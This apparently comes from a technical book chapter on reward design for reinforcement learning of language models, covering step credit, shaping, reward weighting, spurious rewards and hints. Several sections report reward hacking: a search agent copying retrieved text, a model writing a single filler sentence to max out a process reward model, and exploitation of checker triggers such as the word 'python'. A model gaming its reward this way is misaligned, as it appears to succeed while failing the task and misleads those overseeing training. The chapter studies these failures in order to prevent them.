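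For models that had already trained on the quote, an edit-distance reward could do worse than the sparse one, probably because it gives too little extra credit for an exact match. Suppose a GRPO group has one exact copy, six copies with a single wrong letter and one unrelated sentence that scores 0.2. The exact copy has an advantage of +0.43 and the flawed copies have +0.37, so the update reinforces them almost equally. With a pass-or-fail reward, the exact copy would have an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven outputs would have −0.38 each.

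A reward based on edit distance can change which answer earns the most on average. Suppose the right answer is a three-letter code, and the prompt leaves AAB, ABA and BAA equally likely. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model does best by picking any of the three, each of which is right a third of the time. Under edit distance, AAB earns 0.56 on average, while AAA earns 0.67 because it is always one letter away from the right answer. The model would therefore learn to answer AAA, even though it is never right.

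### Credit for steps in a solution

Clay and colleagues also tested a graded reward on the AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many integer pairs $(x, y)$ between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so either $3x = -2y$, which 67 pairs satisfy, or $4x = 3y$, which 51 satisfy. The pair (0, 0) satisfies both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

A 32-billion-parameter language model read each finished solution and gave credit for five milestones.

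| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Sets up a valid method, such as factoring | 0.05 |
| Finds the relationships between $x$ and $y$ | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the pairs correctly for at least one relationship | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the pair that was counted twice | 0.25 |

The credit increases so that the model earns more by continuing after the easy steps. An answer of 117 scored 1 before deductions, and an answer of 118, which comes from forgetting to subtract the repeated pair, scored 0.6. Solutions lost 0.5 for not boxing the final answer and 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching 117, with a minimum score of 0.

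| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | After sparse reward | After step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Original | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The original model reached near-complete success with step credit but made only a small gain without it. Some of its solutions combined steps differently from the solution used for supervised training. Step credit added almost nothing for the version already trained on that solution, because the sparse reward was enough.

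The version trained to avoid the answer 117 never gave it, but its average reward rose to about 0.6. The researchers interpret this rise as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. However, 0.6 is also the most an output could earn without answering 117, whether by completing all five milestones or by answering 118. Once nearly every output scores 0.6, the rewards no longer vary enough to change the model. A rising average reward is therefore poor evidence that full success will follow.

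The milestones and the special score for 118 came from a known solution to the only problem in the test. Anyone who can write a list of milestones like this could usually write a worked solution for supervised training instead. The result shows that accurate credit for steps can work, but not that a general grader could supply it for thousands of problems.

### Whether the models learned something new

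Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed, accurate reward can teach a model behaviours it almost never produced before. They present this as a reply to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The starting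 models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. The researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses don't explain these results.

All of these runs used pass-or-fail rewards, so graded rewards might still give a different result. But the successes reported by Clay's team are consistent with the earlier finding. The original model already solved the AIME problem in 3.92% of attempts, which gives it about a 92% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. After training with step credit, it solved the problem in 92.2% of single attempts. Qwen3-1.7B already produced the film quote about once in 200 outputs. In both tasks, every version that started at 0.00% stayed there.

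Even pass-or-fail rewards may not always cause a loss of variety. In the MaxRL experiments, the trained model still solved more competition problems than its starting model when both had thousands of attempts at each problem. Training on a stronger model's solutions is a more reliable way to add abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way beat its starting model at every number of attempts they tested.

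### Potential-based shaping

Adding partial credit to a reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen (2016) describes an early example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

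Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each situation $s$ is. Moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), riding away from the goal costs exactly as much as riding towards it earned, so a full circle earns nothing.

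For a language model, $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the prompt plus the finished output. Adding up the extra rewards, each discounted to the start, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each middle term is added once and subtracted once, so only the two end terms remain (a telescoping sum). Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training programs for language models use $\gamma = 1$, in which case the theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the end. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt.

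This shaping therefore has no effect if GRPO gives each whole output a single score, because it adds the same constant to every output in the group and subtracting the group mean removes that constant. If the designer keeps a non-zero potential at the end, the total differs between outputs, but the shaping becomes an ordinary graded reward without the guarantee, like the edit-distance reward.

The shaping can only help if the program assigns credit step by step. Suppose a solution's potential starts at 0.1, rises to 0.5 after correct factoring, then falls to 0 after a counting error, and the solution fails. The extra rewards are +0.4 for the factoring and −0.5 for the error. If each step receives only its own reward, the update reinforces the factoring and discourages the error. This works well if the potential is close to the model's real chance of success at each point. Otherwise, the shaping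 can mislead the model.

Many programs instead credit each step with all the rewards that follow it. The factoring step then receives −0.1 and the step with the error receives −0.5. Each value is the final reward of 0 minus the potential before that step. The potential acts as a baseline that depends only on the text so far, so it can reduce noise without changing the expected update.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn how much reward to expect from each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the benefit of shaping depends on the algorithm's initial estimates, and that shifting the potential can increase it. GRPO keeps no such estimates. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes learning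 a shaping function from a range of tasks and adding it to a reward model, but a learned potential cancels in the same way if the program scores only whole outputs.

### Rewarding progress

A natural choice of potential is the chance of reaching a correct answer from the current point. The reward for a step is then the change in that chance, which Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call progress in *Rewarding Progress*. They multiply progress by a weight and add it to the usual reward for a correct final answer, giving each step its own credit.

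A second model, the prover, is used to measure progress because the trained model's own chance of success adds nothing. The policy gradient already reinforces steps that raise that chance, so adding it again only makes the update larger. If the trained model nearly always fails, its chance of success is also close to zero before and after every step.

The prover must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because a very weak one fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds even after a useless step, such as restating the question. One way to build a prover is to take the best of $K$ attempts by the trained model, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$ if a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$. For example, $q$ might be 5% after a good step and 1% after a poor one.

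| Attempts $K$ | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 4 | 19% | 4% | 15 points |
| 32 | 81% | 28% | 53 points |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 8 points |

The best $K$ depends on how capable the model already is. Setlur and colleagues prove, for a simplified update rule, that the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the model takes, and shrinks if the prover's ranking of those steps differs strongly from the model's.

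In a small experiment, a model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens and earned the final reward only if the whole sequence appeared. With progress rewards from a suitable prover, it succeeded every time after 350 rounds of training, while the final reward alone was ineffective. Much weaker or stronger provers didn't help because their progress scores were mostly close to zero.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition-style mathematics problems. Using a prover to finish every partial solution during training would be slow, so they trained a separate network to predict progress from examples collected in advance. Both models ended more than 7% more accurate than models trained with the final reward alone, and matched those models' accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth of the samples. Earlier automatic step rewards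 had improved accuracy by only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the prover doesn't have to be stronger than the model it helps to train.

Progress rewards also helped the smaller model solve more problems when it had many attempts. With 64 or more attempts per problem, training on the final reward alone left it worse than the supervised model, the same pattern that Yue's team found. Training with progress rewards avoided this. Combining progress rewards with a search over possible next steps also solved many problems that the supervised model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

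This is better evidence of new abilities than a single AIME problem, but 256 failures are still consistent with a success probability of up to about 1.2%. The models had also received supervised training, including on their own correct solutions, so they started with some successes to build on. On the graph-search task that the starting model never solved, progress rewards did not get training started.

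## Setting reward weights and detecting rewards earned the wrong way

Most training runs reward more than one thing. The company might want the right label, in the right format, in a short reply, but GRPO uses a single number for each output. The usual approach is to add the rewards together, with a small weight on anything less important than correctness. GRPO can cancel that small weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group.

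### How a bonus of 0.1 acts like a bonus of 1

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the required format earns a bonus of 0.1. If all eight outputs for a hard problem are wrong but four are well formatted, four earn 0.1 and four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of these rewards are both 0.05, so each well-formatted output has an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05)/0.05 = +1, and each of the others has an advantage of −1. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5.

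The size of the format bonus matters only if correctness also varies. Suppose one of the four well-formatted answers is correct. With a bonus of 0.1, it scores 1.1 and has an advantage of +2.62, while the three wrong but well-formatted answers have −0.21 and the four unformatted ones have −0.50. With a bonus of 1, the advantages would be +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90, so the update would reinforce the three wrong answers for their format.

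On a prompt with a success probability of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in those groups the format bonus determines the whole update. This can help early in training, because the checking program needs a readable answer. The bonus stops having any effect once every output in a group is well formatted. It does harm if it favours something that makes correct answers less likely, such as stopping before the reasoning is finished.

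### Sums, gates and separate normalisation

A gated reward includes the secondary credit only for correct answers. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for a well-formatted one, the weighted sum is $c + 0.1f$ and the gated reward is $c + 0.1cf$.

Another option is to calculate a separate advantage for each component, add them as $A_c + 0.1A_f$, and then rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed this method in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, 2026). *Decomposer* (2026), which turns symbolic music into programs, uses the method because the component that varies most can dominate a plain sum of rewards, even if the others have substantial weights.

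The table compares the three methods on the two groups above. The figures for separate normalisation are from before the batch rescaling.

| Method | One correct: correct answer | One correct: wrong, formatted | One correct: wrong, unformatted | All wrong: formatted | All wrong: unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +2.62 | −0.21 | −0.50 | +1 | −1 |
| Gate | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
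| Separate normalisation | +2.75 | −0.28 | −0.48 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

When no output is correct yet, a strict gate makes every reward 0, which brings back the zero-signal problem. The weighted sum trains format at full strength. Separate normalisation initially keeps the format weight at 0.1, but rescaling over the batch can cancel that weight. If no output in the batch is correct and half of each group is well formatted, the batch standard deviation is 0.1, and dividing by it returns the format advantages to +1 and −1. If one group in ten contains a correct answer, as in the example, the format advantages in the other nine are about +0.29 and −0.29.

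A model that almost never succeeds therefore needs ungated format credit, or a warm start that teaches the format, before a gate can help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, describes how DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops groups in which every output has the same reward. A format bonus can make the rewards differ in a group where every output is wrong, so the filter keeps the group. To drop such groups, the program has to filter on correctness alone.

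Leaving out the division by the standard deviation preserves the reward weights, but it didn't work well in NVIDIA's tests. NVIDIA trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, and GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format. A likely reason is that the division enlarges the format reward in groups where correctness doesn't vary.

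### Rewards for short answers

A length reward conflicts with the correctness reward more directly than a format reward does. Suppose an output earns 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying under a length limit. In a group of eight, two outputs are correct and short, two are correct and long, and four are wrong and short. The short correct answers score 2 and the rest score 1, so the long correct answers get the same advantage as the wrong ones, −0.58. With a gate that gives the length reward only to correct answers, the wrong answers score 0, and the advantages become +1.51 for short correct answers, +0.30 for long correct ones and −0.90 for wrong ones.

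Liu and colleagues saw this competition when they trained small reasoning models from DeepSeek with one point for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped. With GRPO, accuracy started to fall again after about 400 steps.

Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it changed the share of over-long answers on AIME 2024 by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect than lowering its weight.

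| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, weighted sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the version that combined the gate with separate normalisation was more accurate than the starting model. AIME has 30 problems, so differences of two or three points are uncertain. On the other four mathematics tests, this version was the most accurate of the four trained versions on two and within half a point of the most accurate on the other two.

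Yang and colleagues' survey describes several other methods that make the length limit more flexible. DAPO penalises answers that exceed a threshold, and the penalty grows with the excess length. LCPO states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it. LEASH strengthens the penalty when answers exceed the target and relaxes it when they are shorter. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers over a hard limit, which it tightens with each round of training.

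Even a small penalty can have a large effect in a group with no correct answers. If seven wrong outputs score 0 and an eighth loses 0.05 for running slightly too long, the eighth's advantage is −2.65. Gupta and Joshi note that penalising answers cut off by the length limit also adds noise to the reward, because the reasoning may have been sound. They report that leaving such answers out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

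### A search agent whose reward rose while its accuracy fell

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. The reward was the answer's F1 score plus a grounding score, which measured how much of the answer's wording came from the retrieved passages, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed search calls. A wrong answer could still earn the full grounding score and avoid every penalty.

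At step 500, the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The grounding score was about 88%, and the model made roughly one search per question. These figures fit a model that searches once and copies something from the results. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, truncated outputs. Verma doubled the length limit and the collapse happened again, which suggests the limit wasn't the cause.

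Changing the weights would probably have moved the problem elsewhere, since some mixture of secondary credits would still have been easier to earn than a correct answer. Verma replaced the sum with a gate:

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,(\text{grounding} - \text{penalties})$$

Here $F$ is the F1 score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$. The grounding credit and penalties already include their weights. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.17 at $F = 0.3$, 0.31 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

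A smooth gate helps more than a hard one because it gives partly correct answers some of the secondary reward, which creates more reward differences for the policy update to use. Verma argues that the smooth gate is better partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. Verma also warns that a smooth gate still brings back the zero-signal problem if almost every answer is entirely wrong.

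The formula has two side effects. It applies no penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer scores 0 whether it follows two searches or 20. It can also score a right answer below a wrong one if the penalties are large. For a perfect answer, this happens when the penalties exceed the grounding credit by more than 1/0.73, or about 1.37.

Verma then tested simpler versions of the reward. With F1 as the only reward, the model made more and more useless searches, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. Training with the ungated sum didn't collapse in this test, but the results were worse than with the gated reward. A gate of constant strength did worst among the changes to the reward's structure. The tests that removed one secondary component at a time are incomplete, so they don't show which components matter.

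The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two later tests of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. The evidence that accuracy fell as reward rose is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much it fell.

### Verma's failed attempt at separate normalisation

Verma also tried normalising the search agent's five reward components separately. The book calls this method GDPO, but it is Verma's own Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, not NVIDIA's GDPO. None of the four variants beat the gated sum. One crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and one had learned nothing by about step 250.

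Verma blames correlations between the components, which made their updates partly cancel. This happens when components conflict, for example when an extra search improves grounding but adds to the cost. Correlation alone isn't enough, because components that rise together reinforce each other.

Dilution of the correctness reward is another likely cause, and Verma lists it for two of the variants. Normalising gives every component the same spread, however little it varied before. If seven outputs make two searches and the eighth makes three, the eighth output's advantage for search count is −2.65, equal in size to the advantage for being the only correct answer. Unless correctness has a larger weight, it counts only as much as each of the other four components.

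These runs are therefore weak evidence against NVIDIA's method, which did better with two or three components on other tasks. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version to train a different search agent, so the type of task alone may not explain Verma's failure.

### Gaming a step-level reward

When a reward scores each step of a solution, a model can learn to earn high scores without solving the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO. The only reward came from a process reward model, a network trained to score reasoning steps.

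With one such model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen scorer detects the first mistake in a solution, and the reward was the lowest score of any solution step, so this sentence earned a high reward because it makes no mathematical claim that could be wrong.

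To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, the researchers had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, but it fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased, so 43% of the gain came from wording. Accuracy stayed so low that the other 57% may not have come from better reasoning either.

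A scorer can pass simpler checks and still fail in training. Rephrasing existing solutions changed the Qwen scorer's reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The scorer had also resisted a direct search for token strings that would raise its scores.

The experiment was a hard test because a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves very few AIME problems and the reward gave no credit for a correct final answer. Setlur's team got better results by adding step rewards to a correctness reward instead of replacing it.

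### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

A scorer that makes frequent mistakes can do less damage than one with a single reliable flaw. Suppose a checking program wrongly accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction $b$ of correct ones, at random. Correct answers then earn $1-b$ on average and wrong ones earn $a$, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

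$$J = 1 - a - b$$

With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, the difference $J$ is 0.7. Training becomes slower but still favours correct answers as long as $J$ is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on the MATH-500 test with accurate rewards and 72.0% when the program reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Tolerance for reversed rewards varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of the questions were reversed.

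Errors that the model can trigger are more dangerous. In another study they review, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the model gained from the trigger and how often it already produced it, since a model finds flaws in the reward, like correct answers, by sampling them.

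The checker for the customer messages would have such a flaw if it accepted any reply that contains the right label, because a reply that lists all four labels would always pass. Conversational models often repeat the options they are given, so the model would probably learn to do this quickly during training. The company can test for the flaw by running the checker on an empty reply, a reply that lists every label and a polite refusal, and confirming that all three score 0.

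### Improvement from random rewards

An increase in test accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned anything about the task from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that contained little or no information about correctness. The table gives the gain on MATH-500 in percentage points.

| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
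| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

If rewards are random, each output's expected advantage is zero, so the plain policy gradient shouldn't favour any behaviour. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the rule that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. If the limit is a 20% rise, a token with probability 0.01 stops getting upward pushes once it reaches 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 never reaches its limit, because that would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Over many random updates, this asymmetry can make already likely behaviour even more likely.

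In Qwen2.5-Math, one such behaviour is writing out reasoning as program code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Other researchers emphasise different causes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to data contamination, meaning that the model's training text included test problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates memorised answers. These explanations can overlap, since a model is also likely to produce an answer it has memorised. Besides Qwen, spurious rewards also helped a Llama model in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), but only on two logic tasks.

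In 2026, Clay and colleagues showed that the choice of prompts also matters. They gave every output a random reward between 0 and 1. When trained on 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics tests, as in the earlier study. When trained on 10,000 varied chat prompts, it hardly improved on one test and got worse on the other, and its entropy jumped at the first step.

OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics, got worse in both settings. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. After training on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed around step 400.

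Clay's team concludes that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do on those prompts, which helps only if that behavior is usually right. The narrow sets were also 100 times smaller, so training repeated each prompt far more often. The experiments don't separate the effect of this repetition from that of subject matter.

### Two control runs

Two extra training runs can show how much of an improvement comes from the reward for correctness. Both should use the same starting model, prompts, number of steps and test as the real run.

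For the random-reward control, the program can calculate the real rewards and then shuffle them within each group. A group with two correct answers out of eight still has two rewards of 1, but they go to random outputs, so the advantages are the same size as in the real run. Flipping a coin for each output would match the real run less closely, because it gives mixed rewards in 99% of groups of eight, even on prompts where the real rewards would all be 0.

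The format-only control rewards any valid answer, right or wrong. Suppose that after a short supervised phase, 60% of the customer-message model's outputs are valid labels, picked at random, and its accuracy is 15%. A format-only run could raise accuracy to 25% by making every output a valid label, without teaching the model anything about the messages. If the real run reaches 28%, format can account for 10 of the 13 points gained. If it reaches 90%, most of the gain comes from choosing better labels.

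Format can also affect results on tasks outside the training set, which *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines. A check that takes less compute is to rescore the starting model with a more lenient answer extractor. If its accuracy rises nearly to the trained model's, the starting model could already produce the correct answers, and training mainly changed how it wrote them.

Controls are most important with Qwen models, because even a useless reward can produce a large gain in them. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new training method on several model families. A company training only one model for its own use can skip that, but it should still run both controls before crediting the improvement to its reward. If full runs are expensive, shorter runs on part of the data are enough to reveal a large effect.

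## Using easier tasks, hints and demonstrations to produce the first successes

A well-designed reward can't start training if no output earns it. Suppose the company also wants the customer-message model to calculate refunds. The model always writes an amount in the right place, but the calculation takes ten steps. If it gets each step right 40% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole calculation right with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001. The billing message had the same success probability, but here a mask or format reward can't raise it because the format is already correct.

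A refund that takes only three steps succeeds with probability $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, so about 41% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The company could therefore mix in simple refunds, or put the first seven steps of a long refund in the prompt. It could also add a correct solution to the group, repair a failed attempt, or sample many more outputs.

### A task with no rewards at all

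In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used the graph-search task mentioned earlier, which they call Degree-10-Path-10. Each graph is a star with ten branches, and each path from the centre to the end of a branch has ten nodes. The prompt lists the graph's connections as pairs of numbers, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the exact path earns a reward.

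The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never found the path. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes would be right about a tenth of the time by choosing one at random, so the starting model probably couldn't do even that. The researchers tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation
- VinePPO, which credits each step with the change in the model's own chance of success
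- progress rewards, which use a prover's chance of success instead
- best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which aims for at least one success in N attempts, to encourage varied outputs

All four stayed at zero, although VinePPO and progress rewards ran for about five times as long as the other two. The researchers had to write some of the methods' code themselves, so bugs could explain this. But all four methods solved Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, on which the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time. The study deliberately left out supervised training, so it doesn't show that a warm start would fail.

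### Why credit for steps gave no useful signal

VinePPO samples three continuations from the point before a step and three from the point after it. If all six fail, the step's credit is 0 − 0 = 0, however good the step was. Progress rewards had the same problem, because their prover took the best of four attempts by the starting model, and those attempts also always failed.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs. These provers gave non-zero credit about 50% and 60% of the time, but the trained model still never succeeded. Its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers believe that the provers were too different from the model being trained.

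The provers may also have been too strong. If 65% is the accuracy of a single attempt, the best of four attempts from the start of the problem would be correct 98.5% of the time. A good step could hardly raise that rate, so most of the non-zero credit would be negative. Negative credit discourages a step without identifying a better one.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning had a similar weakness. When nearly every output fails, its formula penalizes each failure with a weight of about $N-1$, or 7 in this study, which used $N=8$. On Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, these large weights made the model repeat characters. Strengthening the KL penalty stopped the repetition, but the model still learned nothing.

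Graded rewards have worked elsewhere when they were computed from the output itself. In the AIME experiment by Clay's team, the model earned credit for each milestone, whether or not any continuation reached the answer. A comparable reward for the graph task could count how many consecutive nodes in the answer are connected in the graph. This would teach the model to follow a branch, and it would then sometimes succeed by choosing a branch at random. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test such a reward.

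### Adding easier graphs

Mixing in an equal number of Degree-5-Path-5 graphs was enough to get training started with plain Dr. GRPO, with only the data changed. Other easy graphs didn't help.

| Easier graphs added | What the model learned | Solved the large graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-5-Path-5 | Probably to follow a branch to its end, then try another | Yes |
| Degree-2-Path-5 | To explore only two branches | No |
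| Degree-5-Path-2 | To look up a single connection | No |
| All three kinds | To solve every size in the mix | Yes |

In the two failed runs, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easier half of the data. The shortcuts it had learned did not work on the large graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty level, since it is hard to predict which one will help the model learn the right skill.

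One of the stronger provers had trained only on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, yet it solved about 65% of the large ones. So training on the easier task first and then switching would probably work too. The evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model, and the method still needs some tasks the model can already solve.

### When easy problems slow down hard ones

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that adding easy math problems to training could make a model improve less on hard ones. They selected 256 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. After training on these alone, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. Adding 256 easier problems, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time, cut this to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 easy problems cut it to 2.2%.

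The researchers attribute this to ray interference, in which training favours problems that already earn rewards and slows progress on the others. The gradient calculation for the billing message shows how this can happen, since a message with a success probability of 0.5 had a gradient about 2,500 times as large. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, the easy problem interfered more when it was unrelated to the hard one.

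In the final evaluation, the starting model solved the hard mathematics problems in 0.57% of attempts, so training on those problems alone could produce some successes, and adding easy problems diluted that weak signal. Training on the hard graphs alone provided no such signal, and the easier graphs that helped required the same search skill.

A company that mixes easy and hard tasks should track success on the hard ones separately. If success on the hard tasks stalls while the overall reward rises, adding more easy tasks is unlikely to help.

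### Putting part of a solution in the prompt

Qu's team designed POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) for problems that come with a written solution:

1. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and sample outputs from the starting model with each opening part as a hint.
2. Keep the shortest hint that leads to at least one success. If none does, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
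3. Make a second version of the problem that includes the hint and an instruction to build on it.
4. Train on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems.

The hint is part of the prompt, so the update doesn't train the model to write it. The hint stays the same length throughout training. The model practices solving the whole problem on the unhinted half of the data.

The table shows results without hints. HMMT is a competition that is generally harder than AIME.

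| Training data | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with hints, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Hints helped most when the data also contained many easy problems. The easy problems greatly improved the AIME score but lowered performance on the hard set, and hints removed most of that drop.

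Qu and colleagues argue that practice with hints helps a reasoning model solve problems without them because the model often restates and rechecks the hinted steps, and so also learns to continue from points it could reach alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more of the problems with hints but did worse on those without, as their explanation predicts.

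Supervised training on the same human solutions left success on the hard problems at 2.0% and lowered the AIME score to 33.9%. Reinforcement learning after a supervised phase solved almost no more of the hard problems than reinforcement learning alone. Short human solutions differ greatly from this model's long reasoning, so imitating them can damage an ability it already has.

### Shortening the hint during training

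*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the hint for each problem as the model improves. With nine of the ten refund steps in the prompt, the model has to get only the last one right. It succeeds about 40% of the time, so it needs 2.5 attempts on average. Once it has mastered that step, the hint can shrink to eight steps, and the success probability is again about 40%. Without hints, the model would need about 9,500 attempts to find a correct ten-step solution.

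AdaBack works without marking where the steps in a solution are. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the share of the solution to reveal, starting at 0 and 1, and picks a random share between them. If the average reward is below 0.5, that share becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise it becomes the new upper limit, and the lower limit returns to 0.

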